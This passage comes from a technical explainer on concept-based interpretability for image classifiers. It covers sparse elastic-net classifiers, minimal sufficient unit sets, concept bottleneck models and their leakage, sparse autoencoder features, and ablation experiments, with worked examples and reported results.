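In the first row, the dense classifier loses 15.6 points of accuracy when it can use only its top ten units per class. Its answer must change on at least 15.6% of the images, so a list of ten units can't fully explain those decisions. The other 2,038 units classify 55.22% of the images correctly on their own, almost as many as the top ten do. The sparse classifier loses only 2.5 points with its top ten units and is nearly useless without them.

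Accuracy in the last column is low partly because the sparse ImageNet classifiers have only a few dozen non-zero weights per class, so few remain once the top ten are removed. More importantly, in the first two rows, the sparse classifier is nearly as accurate with only its top ten weights as with all of them. The robust network needs a longer list, because its sparse classifier loses 14.2 points with only the top ten.

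The network for ten kinds of place shows a different problem. Its top ten units alone are as accurate as all 2,048, but the remaining units are nearly as accurate without them. The top ten are therefore sufficient for good accuracy but hardly necessary, because ten classes are easy enough to tell apart that many different sets of units can do it.

### Sparse classifiers and the elastic net

To get a sparse classifier, researchers keep the trained feature extractor fixed and fit a new linear classifier to its pooled activations, with a penalty on the size of the weights. Wong and colleagues used the elastic net, which minimises

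$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log P_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{c,k}\Big(\alpha\,|w_{c,k}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,w_{c,k}^2\Big)$$

The first term is the loss, which is low when the classifier gives the correct class $y_i$ of each training image $x_i$ a high probability. The second term is the penalty, where $\lambda$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the L1 part (absolute values) and the L2 part (squares). Wong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so the penalty was almost entirely L1.

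The L1 part of the penalty produces exact zeros because it pushes small weights towards zero as hard as large ones. A weight therefore stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the loss faster than it would increase the penalty. An L2 penalty has almost no effect on weights that are already small, because a weight's square hardly changes near zero.

In the simplest case, a linear regression with standardised, uncorrelated units, there is an exact formula. If a unit would have the weight $z$ without a penalty, the elastic net gives it the weight

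$$\operatorname{sign}(z)\,\frac{\max(|z| - \lambda\alpha,\; 0)}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

Here is what happens to three invented units as the penalty gets stronger:

| $\lambda$ | "Bed" weight | "Stove" weight | "Lamp" weight | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | −0.19 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

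This series of classifiers is called the regularization path. Wong and colleagues computed 100 classifiers along it. They began with the smallest penalty that makes every weight zero and ended with a penalty a thousand times weaker. Each fit started from the previous solution, which saves time. The path for ImageNet took about six hours on one graphics processor.

The table also shows that the penalty shrinks the weights that remain nonzero, so a sparse classifier's contributions tend to be smaller than those of an unpenalised classifier using the same units.

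Because units with small activations need larger weights, the penalty would fall hardest on them if the units had different scales. Researchers therefore standardise the activations first, using each unit's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. If the fitted weight is $v_{c,k}$, the unit's contribution is then

$$v_{c,k}\,\frac{a_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The baseline is therefore the unit's average activation. Dividing the weight by $\sigma_k$ and moving the $\mu_k$ term into the constant gives contributions measured against zero.

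Choosing a point on the path means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images and chose the sparsest classifier whose accuracy on those images was within 5% of the best, a threshold they describe as illustrative. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 units per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy.

A unit missing from a class's list may still be relevant to that class, because an L1 penalty sets each unit's median weight across the classes to zero.

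### The sparse classifier is a new model

A sparse classifier uses the same features as the original network but combines them differently, so the concepts that explain its decisions may not explain the original's. For example, it may drop a "pillow" unit and give more weight to a correlated "bed" unit, while the original classifier relies on both.

Similar accuracy doesn't rule out such differences. The dense ResNet-50 is wrong on 25.97% of the test images and the sparse version on 27.76%. If they were never wrong on the same image, they would disagree on 53.7% of the test images. The actual disagreement rate is probably much lower because the two classifiers share their features, but anyone using one to explain the other should measure and report it.

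Wong and colleagues found that discoveries made with a sparse classifier only partly carry over to the original, dense one. In a classifier of toxic comments, the sparse version appeared to treat words for identity groups as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to comments that the sparse version had correctly called toxic changed its answer 74.4% of the time. The dense version called 62.2% of the same altered comments non-toxic. Edits to photographs that reliably fooled the sparse classifier fooled the dense one only in some cases.

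One solution is to replace the original classifier with the sparse one, so that the explanations are exact for the classifier in use. On ImageNet, this lowers the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.8 points. If the original has to be kept, the sparse list is better treated as a hypothesis about its decisions. A quick way to test it is to calculate how much the listed units contribute to the gap between the original classifier's scores for its top two classes. If they account for little of that gap, the list doesn't explain the original decision.

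### What people can do with a short list

Wong and colleagues tested whether sparse weights are easier to understand by asking crowd workers to predict a network's behaviour. Each task concerned one of 100 ImageNet classes, whose name the workers didn't see. They saw five units used to recognise the class, each shown as a synthetic image that strongly activates it, along with its weight. They then guessed which of three photographs the network gave the highest probability for that class.

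| | Dense classifier | Sparse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Right answer belonged to the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Right answer belonged to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Guessing gives 33.3%, so the dense units were almost no help. The last row includes photographs the network scored highly even though they showed something else. Workers often predicted these too, so they weren't just recognising the object.

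The comparison somewhat favours the sparse classifier, though. The researchers drew the five units at random from those whose weights were more than 5% of the largest. The sparse classifier used about 39 units per class, so five were a fair sample. The dense classifier used 2,048, and probably many more of them passed the cutoff, so workers would have learned less about the class score from five units even if each had been as easy to understand. The study also used the robust network and pictures of what activates each unit, so it doesn't show how well people would do with concept labels.

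Ramaswamy and colleagues tested lists of named concepts with 125 participants. Three groups, with lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively, marked which concepts a photograph contained. The interface used their answers to calculate scores for four scene classes. A fourth group instead saw ten example images for each class and guessed which class the network would choose.

| | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct prediction of the network's answer | Median time per image |
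|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The researchers had picked only photographs for which perfect concept recognition would have given the right class, so the wrong predictions, about a third of the total, came from recognition errors. Eight concepts outperformed example images by 4.8 points. With 25 people in each group and standard deviations of 24 and 30 points, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

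When participants could weigh the length of an explanation against how often it matched the network's answer, 28% preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend no more than 32 concepts.

Thirty-two concepts is a reasonable maximum but probably too many for a default. Most of the fall in recognition happened between 8 and 16 concepts, and the results show no turning point at 32. But a reader of a contribution list doesn't have to identify every concept, because the network has already supplied the activations, so the recognition results apply mainly to readers who check the list against the picture. The participants also had little experience of machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

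### Length per class and length per decision

The elastic net limits how many units each class uses on average, but a reader usually sees the list for one image. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that the number of concepts per class and the number per image should be measured separately. ImageNet's pineapple class, for instance, includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field, so it may need many concepts overall but only a few for any one picture.

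Their measure sorts the contributions on an image from largest to smallest absolute value and counts how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. In the bedroom picture, the absolute values are 2.4, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 3.65. The largest three reach only 89%, so the count is four. At a threshold of 75%, two would be enough. Averaging the count over many images gives the typical length of an explanation that covers 95% of the total.

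De Santis and colleagues fitted an elastic net to newly trained concept units on top of a ResNet-50. The resulting classifier used an average of five concepts per decision and reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the original network. Short lists are possible even with 1,000 classes, but this result required replacing the network's own units.

A third length is the number of different units that need a label. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports that an elastic net averaging five units per class still used 809 of ResNet-50's units to distinguish 200 bird species. The number per class also varied, which makes classes harder to compare.

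Their alternative uses 50 units and gives every species five of them, each with a weight of 1. An optimisation program chooses units that correlate with their classes, differ from one another and respond to small regions of the image. The researchers then retrain the feature extractor with these assignments fixed. A class score is the sum of five activations, so the difference between two classes' scores depends only on the units they don't share. In one example, the network tells a Rottweiler from a Doberman only by the head. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the same design to a general-purpose vision network.

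This simplicity has drawbacks. Retraining changes what the units respond to, so any earlier labels are out of date. Since no weight is negative, no concept counts against a class. Opposing concepts appear only when the class is compared with one that uses other units.

### Minimal sufficient sets

We can look for a set of units that is enough to guarantee the existing classifier's decision on one image, instead of fitting a new classifier. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) defines a set of units as sufficient if fixing their activations guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other units take within their allowed range. The set is minimal if removing any one unit would break the guarantee.

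For a linear classifier, this is easy to test. Let $c$ be the predicted class, $d$ a rival, $S$ the set, and $\Delta_k = w_{c,k} - w_{d,k}$. If activations lie between 0 and $u$, the smallest possible gap between the two class scores is

$$\Gamma_d(S) = (b_c - b_d) + \sum_{k \in S} \Delta_k\, a_k + \sum_{k \notin S} u\,\min(0, \Delta_k)$$

The last sum sets every free unit to the value that most hurts the predicted class, which is zero if the unit favours that class and the maximum if it favours the rival. The set is sufficient if $\Gamma_d(S)$ is positive for every rival. We can find a minimal set by starting with all the units and removing them one at a time, keeping every $\Gamma_d(S)$ positive, until no more can be removed.

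In the bedroom picture, "bedroom" leads "kitchen" by 3.0 points. Suppose activations can range from 0 to 2:

| Unit | $\Delta_k$ | Activation | Share of the gap now | Share in the worst case | Possible loss if free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bed" | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| "Lamp" | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "Stove" | −2.3 | 0.5 | −1.15 | −4.6 | 3.45 |
| Unlabelled | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

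Freeing the unlabelled unit and the lamp unit reduces the guaranteed gap to 2.55. Also freeing either the bed unit or the stove unit would make the gap negative, so the minimal sufficient set is "bed" and "stove". The set includes the stove unit, which opposes "bedroom", because the decision depends on its activation staying low. A list of the top two supporting concepts would instead contain "bed" and "lamp".

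A minimal sufficient set of units guarantees the decision, which a top-ten list does not. Unlike the list, though, the set is unranked, and its length depends on the image. If "hotel room" is also a rival class, "bedroom" leads it by only 0.05 points, and the set has to include all four units.

The sets also aren't unique. If two units are interchangeable, the search may be able to remove either one but not both, so the result depends on which it tries first.

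These sets can be very long in practice. Hoarau and colleagues tested a 512-unit network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds. The sets contained 434 units on average when the search tried removing units in their original order, and 372 when it started with the units that had the smallest total effect on the gaps. A slower rule, which kept the smallest gap as large as possible at each step, reduced the average to 354, or 69% of the network's units. One likely reason the sets remain so long is that the guarantee covers every combination of values for the free units, including many that no photograph would produce.

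The method also needs activations with an upper limit, which this network had by design. ResNet-50's activations have no such limit, so a free unit with a higher weight for a rival class than for the predicted class could overturn any lead. A sufficient set would have to include every such unit for all 999 rivals, which is probably almost every unit. Estimating limits from real images would help, but would make the guarantee only statistical.

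In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) get much shorter sets by using a weaker requirement. A set of named concepts is sufficient if the network's answer stays the same when the method erases all other concepts from its features. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient.

But one image can have hundreds of such sets. For correctly classified cars, one version of the search found an average of 548 per image. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for sets that many images share. In most of the cases they studied, every image had at least one set from a list of ten or fewer. Sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer sets.

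To make the search manageable, the paper assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the answer away from the original one. It reports evidence for this in its networks, but opposing concepts can violate the assumption. When only the lamp unit in the bedroom network is active, "bedroom" leads "kitchen" by 0.4 points, but restoring the stove unit puts "kitchen" ahead by 0.75.

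## Use concept directions or purpose-built concept units instead

A list of unit contributions is of little use when most units have no good label, as in many vision transformers. One alternative is to look for concepts in combinations of units, which leaves the classifier unchanged. Another is to replace the last part of the network with units trained to match named concepts, or with features found by a second network.

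### Write the class weights as a sum of concepts

*Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) represents each concept as a direction, a list with one number per unit. Multiplying each unit's activation by its number and adding the results gives a high value where the concept is present. A single labelled unit is the special case in which all the numbers but one are zero.

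The researchers took 660 objects and parts from Broden. For each one, they trained a yes/no classifier on the activations at single positions in the last convolutional layer, then centred its weights and scaled them to a length of one. The result is the concept's direction $\mathbf{q}_i$. They then wrote the class weights $\mathbf{w}_c$ as a sum of directions plus a residual $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\mathbf{w}_c = \beta_1\mathbf{q}_1 + \dots + \beta_n\mathbf{q}_n + \mathbf{r}$$

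The search starts with no concepts and repeatedly adds the one that shrinks the residual most, refitting all the coefficients $\beta_i$ each time and keeping them positive. Multiplying both sides by the pooled activations $\mathbf{a}$ splits the class score in the same way:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i \beta_i\,(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{a}) + \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{a}$$

Dividing each term by the score without the constant gives percentages.

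Suppose a network has two units, the weights for "bedroom" are (2.2, 0.4), and a picture has activations of (3, 1). The score is 2.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 7. If the "bed" direction is (0.8, 0.6), its best coefficient is 2.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 2. The direction then accounts for (1.6, 1.2) of the class weights and leaves a residual of (0.6, −0.8). On this picture, "bed" contributes 2 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 6 points, or 86%, and the residual contributes 1 point, or 14%.

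The percentages vary from picture to picture, even though the class weights and the residual vector stay the same. With activations of (2, 3), "bed" contributes 6.8 and the residual contributes −1.2, for a score of 5.6, so "bed" gets 121%.

They also depend on which concepts are available. If we add a "window" direction of (1, 0), the class weights are exactly 0.67 times "bed" plus 1.67 times "window". On the first picture, "bed" then contributes 2 points and "window" contributes 5, so the share for "bed" falls from 86% to 29%, although the network is the same. The residual is zero, but that is weak evidence for the new explanation, because in two dimensions almost any two directions leave no residual if their coefficients can be positive or negative.

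### What a large residual means

In one of the paper's examples, a network classified a photograph as "topiary garden". "Hedge" contributed 21% of the score, "palm" 8% and "tail" 7%. "Tail" may be there because people often cut topiary into animal shapes. The residual, which is the part the named concepts don't explain, contributed 46%. For a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the mean residual was 65.9%.

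Part of the residual must come from gaps in the vocabulary, which had no colours, textures or materials. Zhou and colleagues warn that even a very large vocabulary might not remove the residual, since a network can use visual features that no human concept describes.

Requiring positive coefficients also adds to the residual. The researchers chose this because they consider negated concepts harder to understand, but it excludes concepts with negative coefficients, so the method gives no proper list of concepts that count against a class. The residual may also include weights that cancel noise and any part of the weights that all classes share, which softmax ignores. Decomposing the difference between two classes' weights, with coefficients of either sign, would remove the shared part and include the opposing concepts.

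Using concept directions instead of units doesn't solve the suppressor problem either. A concept direction is itself the weight vector of a trained classifier, so some of its numbers may be there only to cancel noise.

### How people rated the explanations

Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate on a five-point scale which of two explanations of a network's decision was more reasonable. For each of four networks and each pair of methods, at least 40 workers made 200 comparisons. On average, the workers preferred the concept decompositions to ordinary heatmaps and to lists of units labelled by Network Dissection.

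This shows that the explanations are appealing, but not that they are accurate. One worker preferred a decomposition because it "Explains more items that are usually in a locker room". A method that ignored the network and listed typical locker-room objects could have received the same comment.

In another experiment, explanations that ignored the network would have been less likely to do well. Workers compared explanations of how ResNet-50 and a second network made the same decision. They tended to find ResNet-50 more reasonable than the less accurate AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and they rated two versions of ResNet-50 about equally. The decompositions therefore conveyed something about the networks' quality. However, Grad-CAM heatmaps, which have no concept labels, did almost as well.

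### Train units to match named concepts

Concept directions can only describe what a network has already learned. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead resized one layer to have one unit per named concept, trained each unit to predict its concept, and trained the network to compute its answer from those predictions alone.

They compared three ways of training the concept units and the final classifier. Independent training fits the final classifier on the true concept labels. Sequential training first trains the concept units, then fits the final classifier on their predictions. Joint training fits both parts at once, so the concept units can also change to improve the final answer. The results below are for 200 bird species and 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, with a linear final classifier.

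| | Species accuracy | Concept errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 9.3% |

The concept errors in the last row come from linear classifiers fitted to the ordinary network's activations after it was trained. These classifiers made about three times as many mistakes as the purpose-built units, which is a good reason to train with the concepts from the start if we know which ones we want.

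However, the low concept errors don't prove that each unit detects its concept. The original bird labels were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them. A "black wings" unit could therefore do well by recognising crows, without detecting the colour of their wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts in such models don't appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

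### Concept units without hand labels

Few image collections come with concept labels, so later methods generate them. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, the 2023 paper mentioned earlier for its "NOT" concepts, uses a language model to propose concepts for each class. As Park describes, it then trains a layer on top of a frozen network to reproduce CLIP's scores for how well each concept fits each image, and fits a sparse linear classifier to that layer's outputs. CLIP's scores serve as the concept labels, so errors in those scores limit how reliable the labels can be.

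*VLG-CBM* also gets its concepts from a language model, but checks them with Grounding DINO, a program that draws boxes around whatever a text describes. A concept counts as present if the program detects it with enough confidence. *VLG-CBM* removes concepts that the program never detects, such as "loud music", from the vocabulary.

### Leakage

A concept unit can carry information about the class that its name doesn't mention. Suppose a "red wings" unit has a value of 0.9 on cardinals and 0.7 on tanagers. Both values mean the bird has red wings, but the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. An explanation would attribute the distinction to red wings, even though both species have them.

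Koh and colleagues found a sign of this in a network that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. When joint training put little emphasis on the concepts, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. If the units had represented the concepts they were named after, the correct values should have helped.

One remedy is to pass only "present" or "absent" to the classifier, which removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. This needn't reduce accuracy much. In Park's comparison, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes.

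Leakage can be much worse in models that compute concept values as weighted sums of a frozen network's activations. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. If $W_1$ holds the weights from activations to concepts and $W_2$ those from concepts to classes, then

$$W_2\,(W_1\,\mathbf{a}) = (W_2 W_1)\,\mathbf{a}$$

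With enough concepts, the final classifier can undo whatever the concept layer did. For example, we can add two concept units to the earlier two-unit network, with arbitrary weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and name them "jurisprudence" and "handle". Giving them class weights of 1.3 and 0.9 for "bedroom" restores the original weights, because 1.3 × (1, 1) + 0.9 × (1, −1) = (2.2, 0.4). On the first picture, the concept values are 4 and 2, so the score is still 1.3 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 7. "Jurisprudence" contributes 5.2 of that 7, so the explanation would list it as the main reason for the "bedroom" classification, even though its weights were arbitrary.

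The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Tapli and colleagues trained two linear models of this kind on 100 ImageNet classes. One used terms from an article on Roman law as concepts, and the other used random strings of letters. Both exceeded 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same features.

*VLG-CBM* proves a general version for concept units with random weights. If there are $m$ such units and the network has $n$ features, a linear classifier on the concept units can imitate any linear classifier on the features with an expected squared error of at most

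$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)\lVert \mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The limit falls steadily as $m$ grows, and the error is zero once $m$ reaches $n$. For ResNet-50, 2,048 meaningless concepts would be enough.

### Limit the number of concepts

Undoing a random mixture usually takes many units at once, so a classifier that can use only a few concepts per class should do badly if the concepts are meaningless. *VLG-CBM* therefore compares models at an average of five non-zero weights per class:

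| | Birds (ResNet-18) | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Random concept units | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| Label-free model | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 73.2% |

On ImageNet, the limit separates real concepts from random ones. On birds, random units still beat the label-free model by 15 points, presumably because the underlying network had already learned to separate the 200 species. High accuracy with few concepts is therefore not enough to show that the concepts mean anything, so evaluations also need to report the accuracy of random units on the same task.

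Even that comparison can miss a leak that comes from the labels. VLG-CBM searches an image only for concepts that the language model listed for the image's class. If "curved bill" is listed for just one species, the "curved bill" unit learns to ignore curved bills on all other species, so it detects that species rather than curved bills.

De Santis and colleagues showed this by running the procedure on bird images with random words as the concepts. The model came close to the ordinary network's accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they instead labelled every concept on images of all classes, accuracy fell substantially for both real concepts and random words. VLG-CBM's good results in the table are therefore partly due to labels that reveal the class.

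Tapli and colleagues instead propose replacing the linear concept layer with a small non-linear network. With this network, an irrelevant vocabulary lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts now mattered. They acknowledge that their models still need testing for leakage. A non-linear layer stops the final classifier from undoing the concept layer, but it doesn't force a "red wings" unit to respond only to red wings.

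### Sparse autoencoder features

Choosing the concepts in advance risks missing what the network actually uses. A sparse autoencoder finds candidates in the network's own activations. It rewrites the activations $\mathbf{a}$ as a sum of learned directions $\mathbf{d}_j$, each multiplied by a feature value $h_j$ that is zero on most images:

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_j h_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{e}$$

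where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\mathbf{e}$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Multiplying by the class weights gives

$$s_c = b_c + \mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{b} + \sum_j h_j\,(\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{d}_j) + \mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

The number $\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$ is the feature's class weight, so we can list each feature's contribution without changing the classifier. The last term measures how much of the score the features don't account for.

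This splits the activations, whereas Interpretable Basis Decomposition splits the class weights, so the two can give different results even when they use the same directions. Suppose an autoencoder describes the first bedroom picture with a value of 2 for the "bed" direction and 1.2 for the "window" direction, with a constant of zero. The directions multiplied by these values add up to (2.8, 1.2), so the error is (0.2, −0.2).

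| | "Bed" | "Window" | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the class weights | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 7 |
| Split the activations | 4.00 | 2.64 | 0.36 | 7 |

Both rows add up to the class score, but the main reason for the score differs between them because the two directions overlap. If the directions were at right angles and left no remainder, the rows would be the same. The second row is easier to interpret as an intervention, since removing the "bed" feature from the activations lowers the score by exactly 4.

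An autoencoder's features have no names, so De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, to name them. They showed it ten images that activated each feature and ten that didn't, and asked for a short description. Because they regarded each name as only a hypothesis about the feature, they had GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. They then trained a new unit on those labels rather than putting the feature into the classifier directly.

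On held-out bird images, the new units had an average AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4.1's labels. Other units were built for concepts that a language model had proposed in advance, which Grounding DINO then labelled on images of all classes. Those units reached only 0.62 for Grounding DINO's labels. This suggests that concepts taken from the network are easier to learn, although differences in label quality may explain some of the gap. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet.

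Using autoencoder features directly takes less work. DN-CBM does this with CLIP and names each feature after the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to the feature's direction. In tests by De Santis and colleagues, DN-CBM with a vision transformer reached 60.2% accuracy on ImageNet at an average of five concepts per decision, compared with 72.2% for their own retrained units on ResNet-50. The two methods used different networks, so the gap can't be due only to naming and retraining.

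### Keep only the features a task needs

An autoencoder can produce thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to a particular task. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, select a small set from an autoencoder trained on CLIP-DINOiser, a version of CLIP that uses DINO to improve its features for individual image patches. The selection has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary small network, the teacher, to do the task from CLIP-DINOiser's output.
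2. Find the images on which the features chosen so far predict the teacher's scores worst.
3. In those images, find the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the current selection.
4. Of the features active there, add the one that best accounts for the remaining differences from the teacher's scores.
5. Repeat until the selection is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.

A linear classifier then takes each feature's largest activation across all patches as input. Training randomly drops the features chosen last, so the classifier also works with only the first few and can stop early on easy images. In one example, it needed only two features to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence.

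| Task | Features selected | Accuracy compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 varied ImageNet classes | 34 | +0.3 points |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 points |
| 15 types of machine | 110 | +0.3 points |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 points |
| 102 types of flower | 166 | +1.1 points |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 points |

The selected sets are small compared with the autoencoder's 8,192 features, and on most tasks they barely reduce accuracy. The skin lesion task required far more features than the others, even though it has only seven classes. All of these tasks are narrower than classifying all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which might require a much larger set.

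A short list also makes careful naming practical. Stammer and colleagues used MAIA, an AI agent that tests a proposed name by running experiments, for example on images it has generated or edited. The names still need checking. MAIA named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the feature's top images showed handles that more plausibly belonged to chainsaws.

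Stammer and colleagues also warn that features are selected for helping to match the teacher. If the teacher relies on an irrelevant cue, the selected features will reproduce the mistake.

Some models with learned concepts have no fixed class weights to read. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025), each class score is a weighted sum of concepts that are present or absent, but another network sets the weights for each image. A "vehicle" concept could raise a class score on one image and lower it on another, depending on details such as colour or size. The sum explains a single decision, but there is no general answer to whether "vehicle" supports the class.

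### Choose between the approaches

| | Accuracy | Main doubt about the labels | What the list explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native units | Unchanged | The unit may respond to other things | The original network |
| Concept directions | Unchanged | The direction may include correlated concepts, and the residual is often large | The original network |
| Concept bottleneck | Usually lower | The unit may carry class information | The replacement |
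| Autoencoder features with the original class weights | Unchanged if the error term stays in | The name is a guess made afterwards | The original network |
| Autoencoder features with a new classifier | From slightly higher to clearly lower | The name is a guess made afterwards | The replacement |

For a network already in use, its own units are a sensible starting point because computing their contributions requires no extra model. If unlabelled units contribute too much of the score, concept directions or autoencoder features can supply more names while still explaining the same classifier.

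A concept bottleneck is a better choice when the concepts are known in advance, people can label them in each image, and the bottleneck model itself will make the decisions. Radiologists grading arthritis, for example, already have such concepts. Without reliable labels, autoencoder features are a safer starting point because they at least come from the network's own activations.

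## Test a reading by changing units and images

If the explanation "ski resort, because of the snow" is right, the network should be worse at recognising ski resorts without its "snow" unit. Researchers test this by ablating the unit, which means setting its activation to zero or another fixed value. The network should also be less likely to answer "ski resort" when researchers edit the snow out of the picture.

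Ablation tests only the link from unit to class. If the "snow" unit responds to anything white, zeroing it has the same effect on the answer as if the label were right, so ablation can't reveal that the label is wrong. An image edit also tests the link from concept to unit, because the edit has to change the unit and the unit has to change the answer. However, an edit also changes many other units, so a successful one is harder to interpret.

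In a network such as ResNet-50, a unit's contribution already gives exactly how much the class score changes when the unit is set to zero, but ablation also shows how often the predicted class changes. In a network with more layers after the labelled units, ablation is one of the few ways to measure what a unit does.

### Twenty units for "ski resort"

Bau and colleagues zeroed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier, one at a time and without retraining. They measured how much worse the network became at telling ski resorts from all other scenes. The four units whose removal reduced performance most had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

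They then removed whole groups of units. They had ranked the units on training images but measured the effects of removing them on validation images, so a unit that ranked highly by luck would not make the results look better.

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
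| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The middle column gives equal weight to ski resorts and other scenes. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%. Removing 20 units therefore leaves the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts. Keeping only those 20 preserves most of that ability, but the network can then recognise hardly anything else.

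The other classes gave similar results. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%, but most of that loss must have come from classes other than "ski resort". A fall of 0.7 points averaged over 365 classes totals about 250 points, and "ski resort" can account for at most 100 of them. We would expect the 20 units to matter to other classes too, because they include detectors for snow and trees.

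These results don't test a reading of class weights, because VGG-16 has no single weight from the snow unit to "ski resort" and the researchers had to rank units by ablation. They also looked at the labels after finding the important units. The labels made sense, which is encouraging, but choosing the units by their labels and then predicting the damage from ablating them would have been stronger evidence.

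Perhaps few networks depend so heavily on 20 units. The ResNet-50 described earlier, which classifies ten kinds of place, was nearly as accurate without its top ten units for each class.

Bau and colleagues also compared importance with IoU. Units that were among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than units that were important for one class or none. For example, a snow detector is useful for several classes, and "snow" is in the vocabulary. A unit that helps with only one class may respond to something with no common name, so some of the units most important to a class may have poor labels.

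### The dispute over selective units

If a few units do most of the work for a class, we might expect the units that respond mainly to one class to be the most important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found no such pattern. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

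where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time in three networks and measured the effect on the loss over all test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, more selective units were slightly more important, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, more selective units were less important, with a correlation of −0.428. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units mattered no more than others. They concluded that studying highly selective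 units could be misleading.

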